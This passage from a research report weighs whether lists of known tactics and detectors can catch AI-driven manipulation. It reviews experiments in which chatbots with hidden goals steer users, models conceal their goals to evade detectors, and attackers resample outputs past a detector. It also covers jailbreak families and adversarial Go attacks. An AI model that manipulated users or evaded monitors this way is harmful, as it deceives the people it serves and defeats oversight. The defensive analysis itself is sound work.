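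Advertising provides better evidence that practice carries over to real people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to rewrite advertisers' text. The company had many past ads that differed only in their wording, and it knew which version had drawn more clicks. It trained one model to predict the winner, then used that model as a simulated audience, with its predictions serving to reward a second model for writing text likely to attract clicks.

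Meta tested the new model for ten weeks in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Those with access to it got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those whose model had learned by imitating good ads (p = 0.03). The increase is relative, so a click rate of 3 percent would become about 3.2 percent. Advertisers could edit or reject the suggestions, so some of the improvement may reflect their choices. More clicks don't necessarily mean manipulation, since the ads may simply have been clearer. But the same method would work for any response that a company can count, whether or not that response is good for the customer.

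### How new were the tactics?

Most of these systems found new ways to word or order known tactics. At most one found a tactic that nobody had described.

| System | What it did | Older equivalent | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | Paid only some choices and hid rewards on the other square | Partial reinforcement; selective evidence | New combination, possibly a new tactic |
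| Dezfouli and colleagues, self-control | Saved difficult trials for later | Waiting until people tire | New timing |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, trust game | Repaid well, then kept the money | Confidence trick | New timing at most |
| Musaffar and colleagues | Lied when the loss of trust was worth it | Confidence trick | New timing |
| Liu and colleagues | Asked about concerns, then proposed a plan | Ordinary sales technique | New order at most |
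| Cheng and You | Used evidence, credibility and consequences | Ordinary argument | New wording |
| Ju and colleagues | Chose from eleven listed tactics | The list itself | Better selection only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Wrote ad text that drew more clicks | Copywriting | New wording, as far as clicks can show |

Building trust and then exploiting it is an old trick, and fake investment sites do much the same when they show victims early profits. Partial reinforcement, which means rewarding a behavior only some of the time, as slot machines do, is standard material in introductory psychology textbooks. But a program rediscovered these tactics from choices and rewards alone, so a program might also find tactics that people have missed.

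Burning rewards is the strongest candidate for a new tactic, since it is hard to think of a warning list that includes it. But the rules of the game make it an almost obvious choice, because anyone who has to place 25 rewards on a square and doesn't want the player to find them will look for moments when the player is elsewhere.

Human designers did the same thing in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025). They entered an algorithm based on a hunch that people like regularity in the competition for which the two-square game was invented. The algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target square, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. The algorithm put rewards on the other square only near the end of the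 game or at the same time as a reward on the target, when a player who kept choosing the target would miss them.

The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as those who faced the machine-trained program. The two groups played in separate experiments, so the comparison could hide a small difference between the methods. Still, training doesn't seem to have produced a much more powerful method than the one three researchers devised.

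The competition also produced evidence for the other side. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that quantitative models of choice shaped behavior more successfully than psychological principles did. According to Technion UK (2025), the best schedule came from a computational model called CATIE. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their pattern-based algorithm beat every other entry, including the best one with rewards fixed in advance. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the CATIE result covers only fixed schedules, while the pattern-based algorithm could react to each choice. If so, the quantitative models did best among fixed schedules, but the overall winner was an adaptive algorithm built on a human idea.

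Giving burning a name may not help a defender much. Defenders could add it to a taxonomy as "hiding contrary evidence" and teach it to everyone, but players still couldn't see the rewards they had missed. Without that information, they couldn't recognize the tactic, however old it was.

### How far the games reach

The programs in the two-square game had unusual power over their players. They controlled every outcome, and players had no other information, nobody to ask and little reason to stop. The stakes were also tiny. Under the pattern-based algorithm, players who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about 28 cents in rewards, compared with 24.6 cents for the others. People might explore more carefully if their savings were at stake.

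Large effects in the laboratory often shrink outside it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured an effect of 1.16 standard deviations in their game. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, that found an average effect of only 0.04 after allowing for unpublished failures. They think their figure could be a lower limit, because they chose many details of the algorithm arbitrarily and could improve them. That may be true within the game, but the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a shop or a bank.

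Musaffar and colleagues are more cautious about their own attack, which they believe would be largely ineffective in the real world. Their assistant had to be told after each question who had been right, and that feedback isn't available for most real decisions.

Some businesses have much more of the control and data that these methods need. A social media company, a mobile game or a companion chatbot can decide what each user sees and when a reward arrives, record the response within seconds, and repeat this with millions of people. The company could build a simulated user from ordinary records, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, and choose its own score, such as time spent or money paid. Meta has already used a similar method at scale in an advertising experiment, with clicks as the score. Machine-discovered influence is therefore more likely to appear first in everyday products than in calls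 from strangers, so fraud complaints would be a poor place to look for it.

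## Would a list of known tactics catch a persuasive AI?

The programs in the two-square game influenced people without saying anything, but most people will meet persuasive AI in conversation. A list of known tactics could still protect them if chatbots depend on those tactics and a person or program can recognize them in the text. There is good evidence that chatbots can persuade people without the usual tactics. Whether software can spot the tactics when chatbots do use them depends a lot on how narrow the question is.

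### What makes chatbots persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

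The models' instructions varied at random. The basic version said only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described strategies from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values. The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version. Moral reframing did worse than the basic version, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences before making a case.

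The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call its information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that had only their developers' training.

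This doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the claims. A model told to use evidence may also write more clearly or stay closer to the subject. The correlation between density and persuasion averaged 0.77, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

The researchers also had two open models write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. A separate model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. That rate may not apply to this comparison, but the selected replies probably had some persuasive quality besides the number of claims.

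The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings were close to those of professionals, judged 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims accurate when the model was instructed to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

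The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what made the AI persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that false ones increased persuasion. They also told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. That was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the errors look more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly than a cause of persuasion. If so, a defense that removed every false claim might leave much of the persuasion in place.

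It is less clear how far this applies outside an experiment. The participants were paid, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports the researchers' caution that few people may be willing to have long, demanding conversations about politics. But when the researchers contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained.

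### Why a dense argument raises no red flag

A chatbot can use facts to persuade people without hurrying, flattering or frightening them. It might calmly give twenty figures in favor of a new railway and answer every objection with five more. Nothing in that conversation would match a typical list of warning signs. Adding "gives many facts for one side" to the list would also flag a doctor recommending a vaccine.

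A list of manipulation tactics isn't supposed to catch honest argument, and much of what Hackenburg's team measured may have been legitimate persuasion, since true and relevant facts help people reason. But a persuader can also mislead people with true facts by leaving out the rest, and 25 claims in nine minutes is about one every 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Whether the argument is honest depends on whether the claims are true and what the chatbot left out. People can't see either in the wording, just as players of the two-square game couldn't see the rewards they had missed.

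Some taxonomies do include factual argument, so they match almost everything. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 ordinary conversations with five models about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday subjects. Another model then checked the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies where nobody had asked for persuasion. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3 percent.

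The researchers also labelled popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Only 63.4 percent of these contained any of the techniques, and 22.6 percent used a logical appeal. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and their own experience. They sometimes used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. Part of the difference may be due to length, because chatbots tend to write long answers, which have room for more techniques. Even so, a list based on human pressure tactics would miss most of what these models did, while a list broad enough to cover their techniques would flag practically every reply.

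### Telling a model to manipulate

If a chatbot's persuasiveness came from the usual manipulative tactics, using more of them should change more minds. Google DeepMind tested this on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy or steering money into the riskier of two funds.

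In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal using specific manipulative cues, which are features of a message that raters count as signs of manipulation. There were eight:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or maligning an outside group
- making people doubt the information around them
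- making people doubt their own perception

In another version, the researchers gave the model the same hidden goal but did not instruct it to use the cues, and they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

On public policy, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing at least one cue from 8.8 to 30.3 percent but made little difference to the outcome. People "switched" if they began on the side opposite the model's and crossed over. They "strengthened" their view if they began neutral or on the model's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The researchers' counts give the following percentages for these two kinds of change.

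| Subject and change | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Neither policy difference between the two AI versions was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the cues had no effect. With about 500 people in each group, the switching figures are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of nearly ten points for the manipulative version. But both versions clearly beat the cards, so the model could evidently change minds on policy without instructions to use the cues.

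A monitor that looked for these eight cues would have missed many of those conversations. Each conversation had at least five replies. If the cues in the version without manipulation instructions had been spread randomly across replies, about 63 percent of five-reply conversations would have contained none. The cues probably clustered in certain conversations, which would leave even more without any. Participants didn't seem to find this version suspicious either. On a five-point scale, they rated the policy chatbot an average of 3.7 for being balanced and objective and 4.25 for being helpful, although it was trying to push them to one side.

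The finance and health results give more support for using a list. The model told to use the cues was significantly better at strengthening people's investment preferences, and on health it was better at both kinds of change. On health, the version without those instructions strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. A list that caught the cues might therefore prevent some harm in these areas.

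Another possible explanation for the health results is that the chatbot without manipulation instructions was just worse at conversation. Participants rated it less knowledgeable than the other version (2.8 against 3.3 out of five) and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics made the model stick closely to its script. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the accuracy of their counting, so it is unknown how often the finance and health chatbots used them.

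The researchers also looked at individual cues. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs or behavior. Conversations in which the model maligned an outside group, or cast doubt on other sources of information, were more likely to change beliefs. It would be premature to drop fear from a list of tactics or add maligning because of these results. The model chose when to use each cue, and it may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

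### A live warning that worked

Even if chatbots can persuade people without known tactics, it would help to catch them when they use one. The most impressive result so far comes from DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

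After the chatbot's third reply, people using DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might work on the reader and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

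Participants rated how true they thought a statement on the topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less. Participants with DISARM also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical. The benefit was 0.50 standard deviations, somewhat more than the average of 0.43 for inoculation, and unlike inoculation, DISARM didn't require people to remember a lesson from weeks earlier.

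However, the labels came from the chatbot itself. Before writing each reply, it made a private plan that could include one tactic from a list of 17 and one hidden aim. DISARM read the plan and displayed its contents. The researchers chose this design to test whether accurate warnings help before working out how to produce them. But a real manipulator wouldn't reveal its plans or limit itself to 17 listed tactics, so the experiment shows what a nearly ideal detector might achieve.

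The study also doesn't show that the benefit came from naming the tactics. Participants learned that the chatbot might be manipulating them and what its goal might be, and either could have made them cautious without a list of tactics. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the tags, explanations and summary. Some participants may also have reported less change because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

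Only 4.6 percent of people's messages challenged the chatbot's motives or told it to stop manipulating them, while 28.4 percent disputed what it had said, for instance by asking for sources or explaining why the advice didn't fit their situation. This weakly suggests that the warning made people argue more with the content than with the tactic, though the comparison doesn't include people who had no warning.

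The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether people with DISARM would reject good advice that was tagged by mistake. That matters a lot if the tags have to come from software that makes errors.

### Reading tactics from the text alone

Smith's team did try to produce labels without the chatbot's plan. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies from the text. To compare the labels, the team used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

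κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people each mark 20 out of 100 replies as flattery. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 68 replies (4 that both called flattery and 64 that neither did). If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they agree on 70, kappa is only about 0.06, because 70 is barely more than the 68 expected by chance.

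The two researchers agreed moderately with each other, with kappas between 0.352 and 0.486. The language model's kappas with them were between 0.010 and 0.106, hardly better than chance, and the team gave up on this approach. Part of the trouble is that people disagree about the right answer. No program can match both raters closely when they differ this much, though this model could certainly have come closer.

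Other researchers have had similar difficulty. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) sorted persuasion into just three classes, appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, yet agreement between GPT-4 and a human still reached a kappa of only 0.33. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark covering 15 manipulation strategies, relies on an AI judge and warns that the judge may miss novel or highly contextual tactics.

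DeepMind's cue counts also came from an AI judge. The judge matched experts' labels on 94.8 percent of clear examples, but it matched ordinary raters' labels on only 57.3 percent of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who labelled a small sample of the harder set agreed with the ordinary raters no better than chance, and with the judge only slightly better. The large difference in cue rates between the two policy chatbots is probably real, since the same judge rated both, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

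A more successful detector came from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which studied company chatbots that use a customer's troubles to sell them something. In one example, a customer short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

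The team collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained small language models to tell this kind of exploitation from ordinary salesmanship. The best detector was right 79 percent of the time from the reply alone and 83 percent when it could also read the customer's message, compared with 50 percent for guessing. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62 percent. On a test split evenly between the two answers, 83 percent accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.66, far above that of the language model in the DISARM study.

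The question was much narrower, which probably explains a lot of the difference. The detector only had to decide whether the reply used something the customer had just disclosed to pressure them to buy, rather than choose among 17 tactics. It also had thousands of training examples. And the test left out replies the two AI judges had disagreed on, which presumably removed many of the hardest cases.

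Jiang's team also tested the detector under changed conditions. Rewording the replies made little difference, even when the researchers banned giveaway phrases such as "given your". The detector also worked on models from companies whose models were not used to train it. It did worse on unfamiliar vulnerabilities. Customers in the study disclosed one of four things: distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. The models tended to use a different tactic for each. For example, they told distressed customers that the purchase would bring relief, and customers short of money that it was really a saving.

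A detector trained on three of these situations and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 73 percent. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulative reply a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 50 percent. A detector trained on the same number of replies from all four situations scored 84 percent. The first detector's advantage over guessing was therefore about two thirds as large as the second's, which is fairly encouraging for a largely unfamiliar tactic. But detectors trained on only 824 replies scored between 60 and 66 percent even on familiar vulnerabilities, and a defender facing a new tactic will at first have few examples of it.

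The researchers trained another detector to judge whether a sales push came from the company's instructions or was the model's own advice. It did well when the company gave the assistant a goal it didn't have to hide. When the company also told the assistant to sound neutral and conceal the goal, the detector's AUROC fell to 61 percent on familiar models and 53 percent on unfamiliar ones. When the assistant had to hide its goal by giving only plain facts, the AUROC was 48 percent. Two people who tried the task on 50 replies with concealed goals were right 56 and 66 percent of the time.

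Adding examples of concealed goals to the training raised the 53 percent to 84 percent, so a defender can learn to recognize a kind of concealment it has seen before. Concealment also made the assistants less pushy. The open models promoted the company's choice in 54 percent of replies when they didn't have to hide their goal and 26 percent when they did. If detectors force manipulators to hold back that much, the detectors do some good even when they miss.

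However, Jiang and colleagues chose these variations themselves and did not let an attacker practice against the detector. Practicing could be easy. Hackenburg's team already had models write 12 replies and send the one that seemed most persuasive, and an attacker could also discard any that a detector flagged. If the detector caught 80 percent of manipulative replies and its mistakes were independent, at least one of 12 such replies would get past it 93 percent of the time. The attacker's real advantage would be smaller, because the replies that get through might be less persuasive and similar replies would often get caught together. Still, as with the fixed defenses on language models, the detector may be less accurate against an attacker who can consult it.

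### When most conversations are innocent

If manipulation is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when no attacker is trying to evade it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. DeepMind's judge did about that well on clear examples and far worse on hard ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, the detector would correctly flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 others. Fewer than 2 percent of its 5,085 flags would be right.

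The same detector does much better when manipulation is common.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely varies between services. The assumed false alarm rate isn't especially pessimistic. In simulated conversations where the model's only job was to help someone reach a decision, DeepMind's judge found a manipulative cue in 1.9 percent of replies. If those cues were spread at random, about 9 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. Some of the cues may have been real, but a user who wants to know whether a chatbot has a hidden agenda would count them as false alarms.

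This problem is often easy to miss in experiments because they contain so much manipulation. Every chatbot in the DISARM study was manipulative, so the study's opening notice was always right. On a service where 98 percent of such notices were false alarms, people would probably learn to ignore them, as bank customers do with routine payment warnings, or they might believe them and turn down good advice.

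Raising the share of correct flags mostly means cutting false alarms. For half the flags to be correct in the 1-in-1,000 example, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09 percent of innocent conversations. A detector that cautious usually misses more manipulation. Another option is to send flagged conversations to a second detector. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about a quarter of the conversations flagged by both would be manipulative. In practice, the two detectors will often wrongly flag the same passages, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

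Detectors are better suited to checking a company than to warning an individual. If a shop's chatbot manipulated one customer in five, the detector from the example would flag about 220 of every 1,000 conversations there, compared with about 50 at an honest shop. No single flag would prove much, but a regulator or a platform that hosts many chatbots could easily see the difference and investigate. Either would need access to the conversations and would have to allow for honest businesses that attract more false alarms, such as a debt adviser whose customers often mention money troubles. A shop whose chatbot steered customers with carefully selected facts might be flagged no more often than an honest one.

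## Do defenders learn as fast as attackers change?

When a detector misses a new tactic, the people who run it can retrain it, so it may catch the tactic next time. Laboratory tests of fixed defenses leave this out, because the researchers freeze the defense and then attack it for as long as they like. Banks, email providers and AI companies watch for attacks and respond to them. Attackers who adapt therefore often face defenders who also adapt, and how well the defense holds up depends a lot on which side learns faster.

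### The argument for the defender

A scammer has to use a tactic to profit from it, and each use reveals it to someone who might report it. Suppose he finds a story that gets past all of a bank's warnings and tries it on 500 customers. If one of them reports it, the bank can brief its staff, adjust its filters and alert other banks. That report may protect millions of people he hasn't contacted. Scammers can share scripts too, but a script gets reported sooner when more of them use it.

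Defenders also keep what they learn. Once a filter blocks a message, it can go on blocking it for years with almost no extra effort, while the attacker has to find something else. If only a limited number of tactics work on people, attackers may eventually run short of new ones. Recent AI-assisted frauds have used familiar tactics, which gives this idea some support.

Defenders can also search for attacks themselves before a crime occurs, using the same methods as an attacker. An AI company that tests its own model can see the model's internal calculations, draw on records of earlier attacks, and make as many attempts as its resources allow without having to hide.

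Defenders can win even if they always respond late. Suppose a new tactic costs $10,000 to discover and earns $1,000 a day until somebody blocks it. If defenders always block new tactics within a week, searching for them loses money, even though each one works at first. This reasoning applies better to thieves than to, say, a government trying to influence a foreign election, because the government doesn't need to make a profit.

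### How quickly people report phishing

The best evidence on how fast people report attacks comes from workplace email. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the 15-month experiment in which trained employees clicked on more phishing emails than untrained ones. The company also gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 of them at random times.

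About 10 percent of the reports arrived within 5 minutes of the email, 20 percent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees of a smaller company, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within 5 minutes. They had to estimate this because they never sent thousands of copies of one email at the same time. The 5-minute estimate is a little optimistic. If each report has a 10 percent chance of arriving that early, the chance of getting at least one is 93 percent with 25 reports but only 57 percent with 8. The chance of getting at least one within half an hour is at least 94 percent, even with 8 reports.

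The button also worked on real attacks. In the last five months, employees reported real phishing emails 918 times. The team searched the company's incoming mail for similar messages and identified 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, or about 31 for every report.

Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the experiment, and those told they had caught a malicious email later reported more. The reports were right 68 percent of the time, or 79 percent if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. A second filter sorted out most of the mistakes and left the company's staff with about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. Crowdsourced reports can therefore be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as checking them takes little effort.

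A report of a phishing email helps most if it arrives before anyone clicks. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) measured how often this happened among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, where training had no significant effect. According to their summary, the first report came before the first click in 36 to 55 percent of campaigns. Their detailed results differ somewhat. Of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, 52.9 percent were reported before anyone clicked, with a range from 28.6 to 75 percent across the three groups of employees. With so few emails, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

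The overall figure is about what one would expect if reporters and clickers were equally quick. In this study, 9.6 percent of employees reported the email they received and 10.4 percent clicked on it, so at equal speeds the first reaction would be a report 48 percent of the time. If a better lure drew three clicks for every report, the report would come first only a quarter of the time.

When reports did come first, they were typically about 30 minutes ahead. That is plenty of time for software to remove the email from everyone else's inbox, but it may be too short if a person has to read the report and decide what to do.

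Both studies involved campaigns that sent the same email to many people, which allows one person's report to protect the others. Rozema and Davis think it is unclear how much early reports would help against emails written for one person, especially now that language models can write them. If all 28,830 real phishing emails in the earlier study had used different stories, a search for similar text would have found far fewer of them. To avoid detection, the attacker would also have to vary the links and sending addresses, because a filter can match those regardless of the email's text.

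### Blocking a family of attacks after one example

Defenders would need fewer reports if they could learn a general lesson from each one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether this is possible for language models, using six known kinds of jailbreak. One kind puts the harmful request in code, and another fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying.

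The defender saw one successful attack of each kind. A language model then summarized how the attack worked and wrote imitations that asked for other harmful things, with up to 1,000 attempts for each kind. The researchers mixed these imitations with harmless requests and used the mix to retrain a guard, a separate model that screens requests before the main model reads them.

The success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds then fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tested a variant of each kind that the guard had never seen. One replaced a simple letter-shifting cipher with Morse code, and another misspelled and translated the sensitive words. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

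Most of this improvement came from the imitations. When the team retrained the guard on the six original examples alone, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded, counting both familiar attacks and variants. With all the imitations, about 1.3 percent did. The results also depended on what the defender learned from the imitations. A different defense used them to write rules that matched patterns in the text. It did nearly as well as the guard against familiar attacks, cutting their success rate more than 15-fold, but lost much more of its advantage when the attacks changed.

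This is the best evidence that defenders can learn quickly, but it has two large gaps. First, nobody searched for a way past the retrained guard. The variants were prepared before the defender learned anything, and 12 published defenses passed similarly fixed tests before adaptive attackers broke those defenses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to get around it. Second, every attack in the test was related to one the defender had seen. It is impressive that the guard learned to treat Morse code as another way of hiding a request, but the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a seventh kind of attack.

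The researchers also say that rapid response can work outside the laboratory only if the developer notices new attacks quickly, the developer fixes them quickly, and a single failure does little damage. For the first condition, they assumed in the experiment that the developer could recognize a successful attack afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks, because the harmful answer is in the records for somebody to find.

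Frauds vary a lot in how quickly they do their damage. A caller who pretends to be from the bank can empty an account in an hour, so the first few victims lose their money no matter how quickly the bank learns. A romance fraud may take months, which gives the bank time to learn about the scheme from one victim and interrupt the fraud against another, if it can tell that the two cases are related.

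Other researchers have tried to prepare models for attacks that nobody has reported yet. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained against another model that generated harmful prompts for it to resist. The trained model withstood three well-known adaptive attack programs better than models with other defenses did. Its advantage was clearest against the two that write their attacks in readable language, the kind its developers most wanted to stop. But the developers ran all three programs with default settings, and an attacker who adjusted them to this defense might well do better.

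### Go programs that kept learning and kept losing

The best-known evidence against the defender comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The strongest Go programs play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a simple way to beat them. The attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. The program doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. Another program developed this trick by practicing against KataGo, the leading free Go program, and won 97 percent of their games, even though it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers then learned the trick and used it to beat a range of top programs without a computer's help.

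KataGo's developers responded by having the program practice from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program, which never lost to the original attacker. But when they gave the attacker more practice against the new version, the attacker won 92 percent of its games with only a slight change to the trick. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added examples of newer attacks to the training. The researchers trained another attacker that won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version.

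The team then trained an attacker to beat the program, retrained the program to beat the attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against these attackers, including the early ones. But a new attacker that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions still beat it in 81 percent of games, using less than 5 percent of the computing that went into training the program.

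Almost all of these attacks used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player. After nine rounds of practice, the program could handle particular rings but had not learned the general idea. One new attack, which did not use a ring, won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo by tricking it into giving away two stones in a situation where the rules then stopped it from taking them back.

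Some of the results favor the defender. When the final program examined eight times as many positions before each move, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent, though a different attacker won 42 percent of games against the program even when it examined far more positions. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This doesn't contradict the 5 percent figure, which compares the computing used for one attack with all the computing used for the program, including teaching it to play Go. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a program safe.

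The last attacker in each test also faced a program that was no longer being trained. If somebody had examined the first few lost games and retrained the program, the same attack would presumably have stopped working, and the attacker would have had to find a new one. The Go results therefore support most of the defender's argument, because old attacks stayed blocked and new ones took more effort to find than to fix. But they contradict the hope that attackers will soon run out of new attacks. This is discouraging because the defender in Go had fixed rules, few legal moves to consider and far more skill than its opponent, and people trying to resist manipulation have none of these advantages.

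People may learn from examples better than KataGo did. A beginner who hears about the ring trick once can recognize rings of any shape. The results are a more direct warning for software detectors, which learn from labelled examples much as KataGo did.

### AI-assisted hacking in late 2026

Criminals are using AI to search computer networks for weaknesses. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using tools that combine AI agents with ordinary hacking software, which security testers had developed to check their own defenses. Compared with human hackers, these tools work faster, search more thoroughly, learn instantly from failed attempts and cost little to run.

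But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC thought established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

This mostly favors the defender. Attackers with a machine that could try almost anything succeeded with methods that defenders already knew how to stop. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

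Attackers may not have needed anything new while so many organizations left old weaknesses open. Horne also warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because AI can exploit flaws that organizations have tolerated for years. His colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers will benefit more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term. He argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so automated defenses will struggle to keep up.

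The finding may also soon be out of date. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

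All of this concerns breaking into computers. A company can permanently fix a known hole in its software, but it has no equivalent fix for a customer's trust in a friendly voice. If AI-assisted scammers follow the same pattern as the hackers, they will mostly use the old tactics, which still work, but use them faster and on more people.

### A simple race

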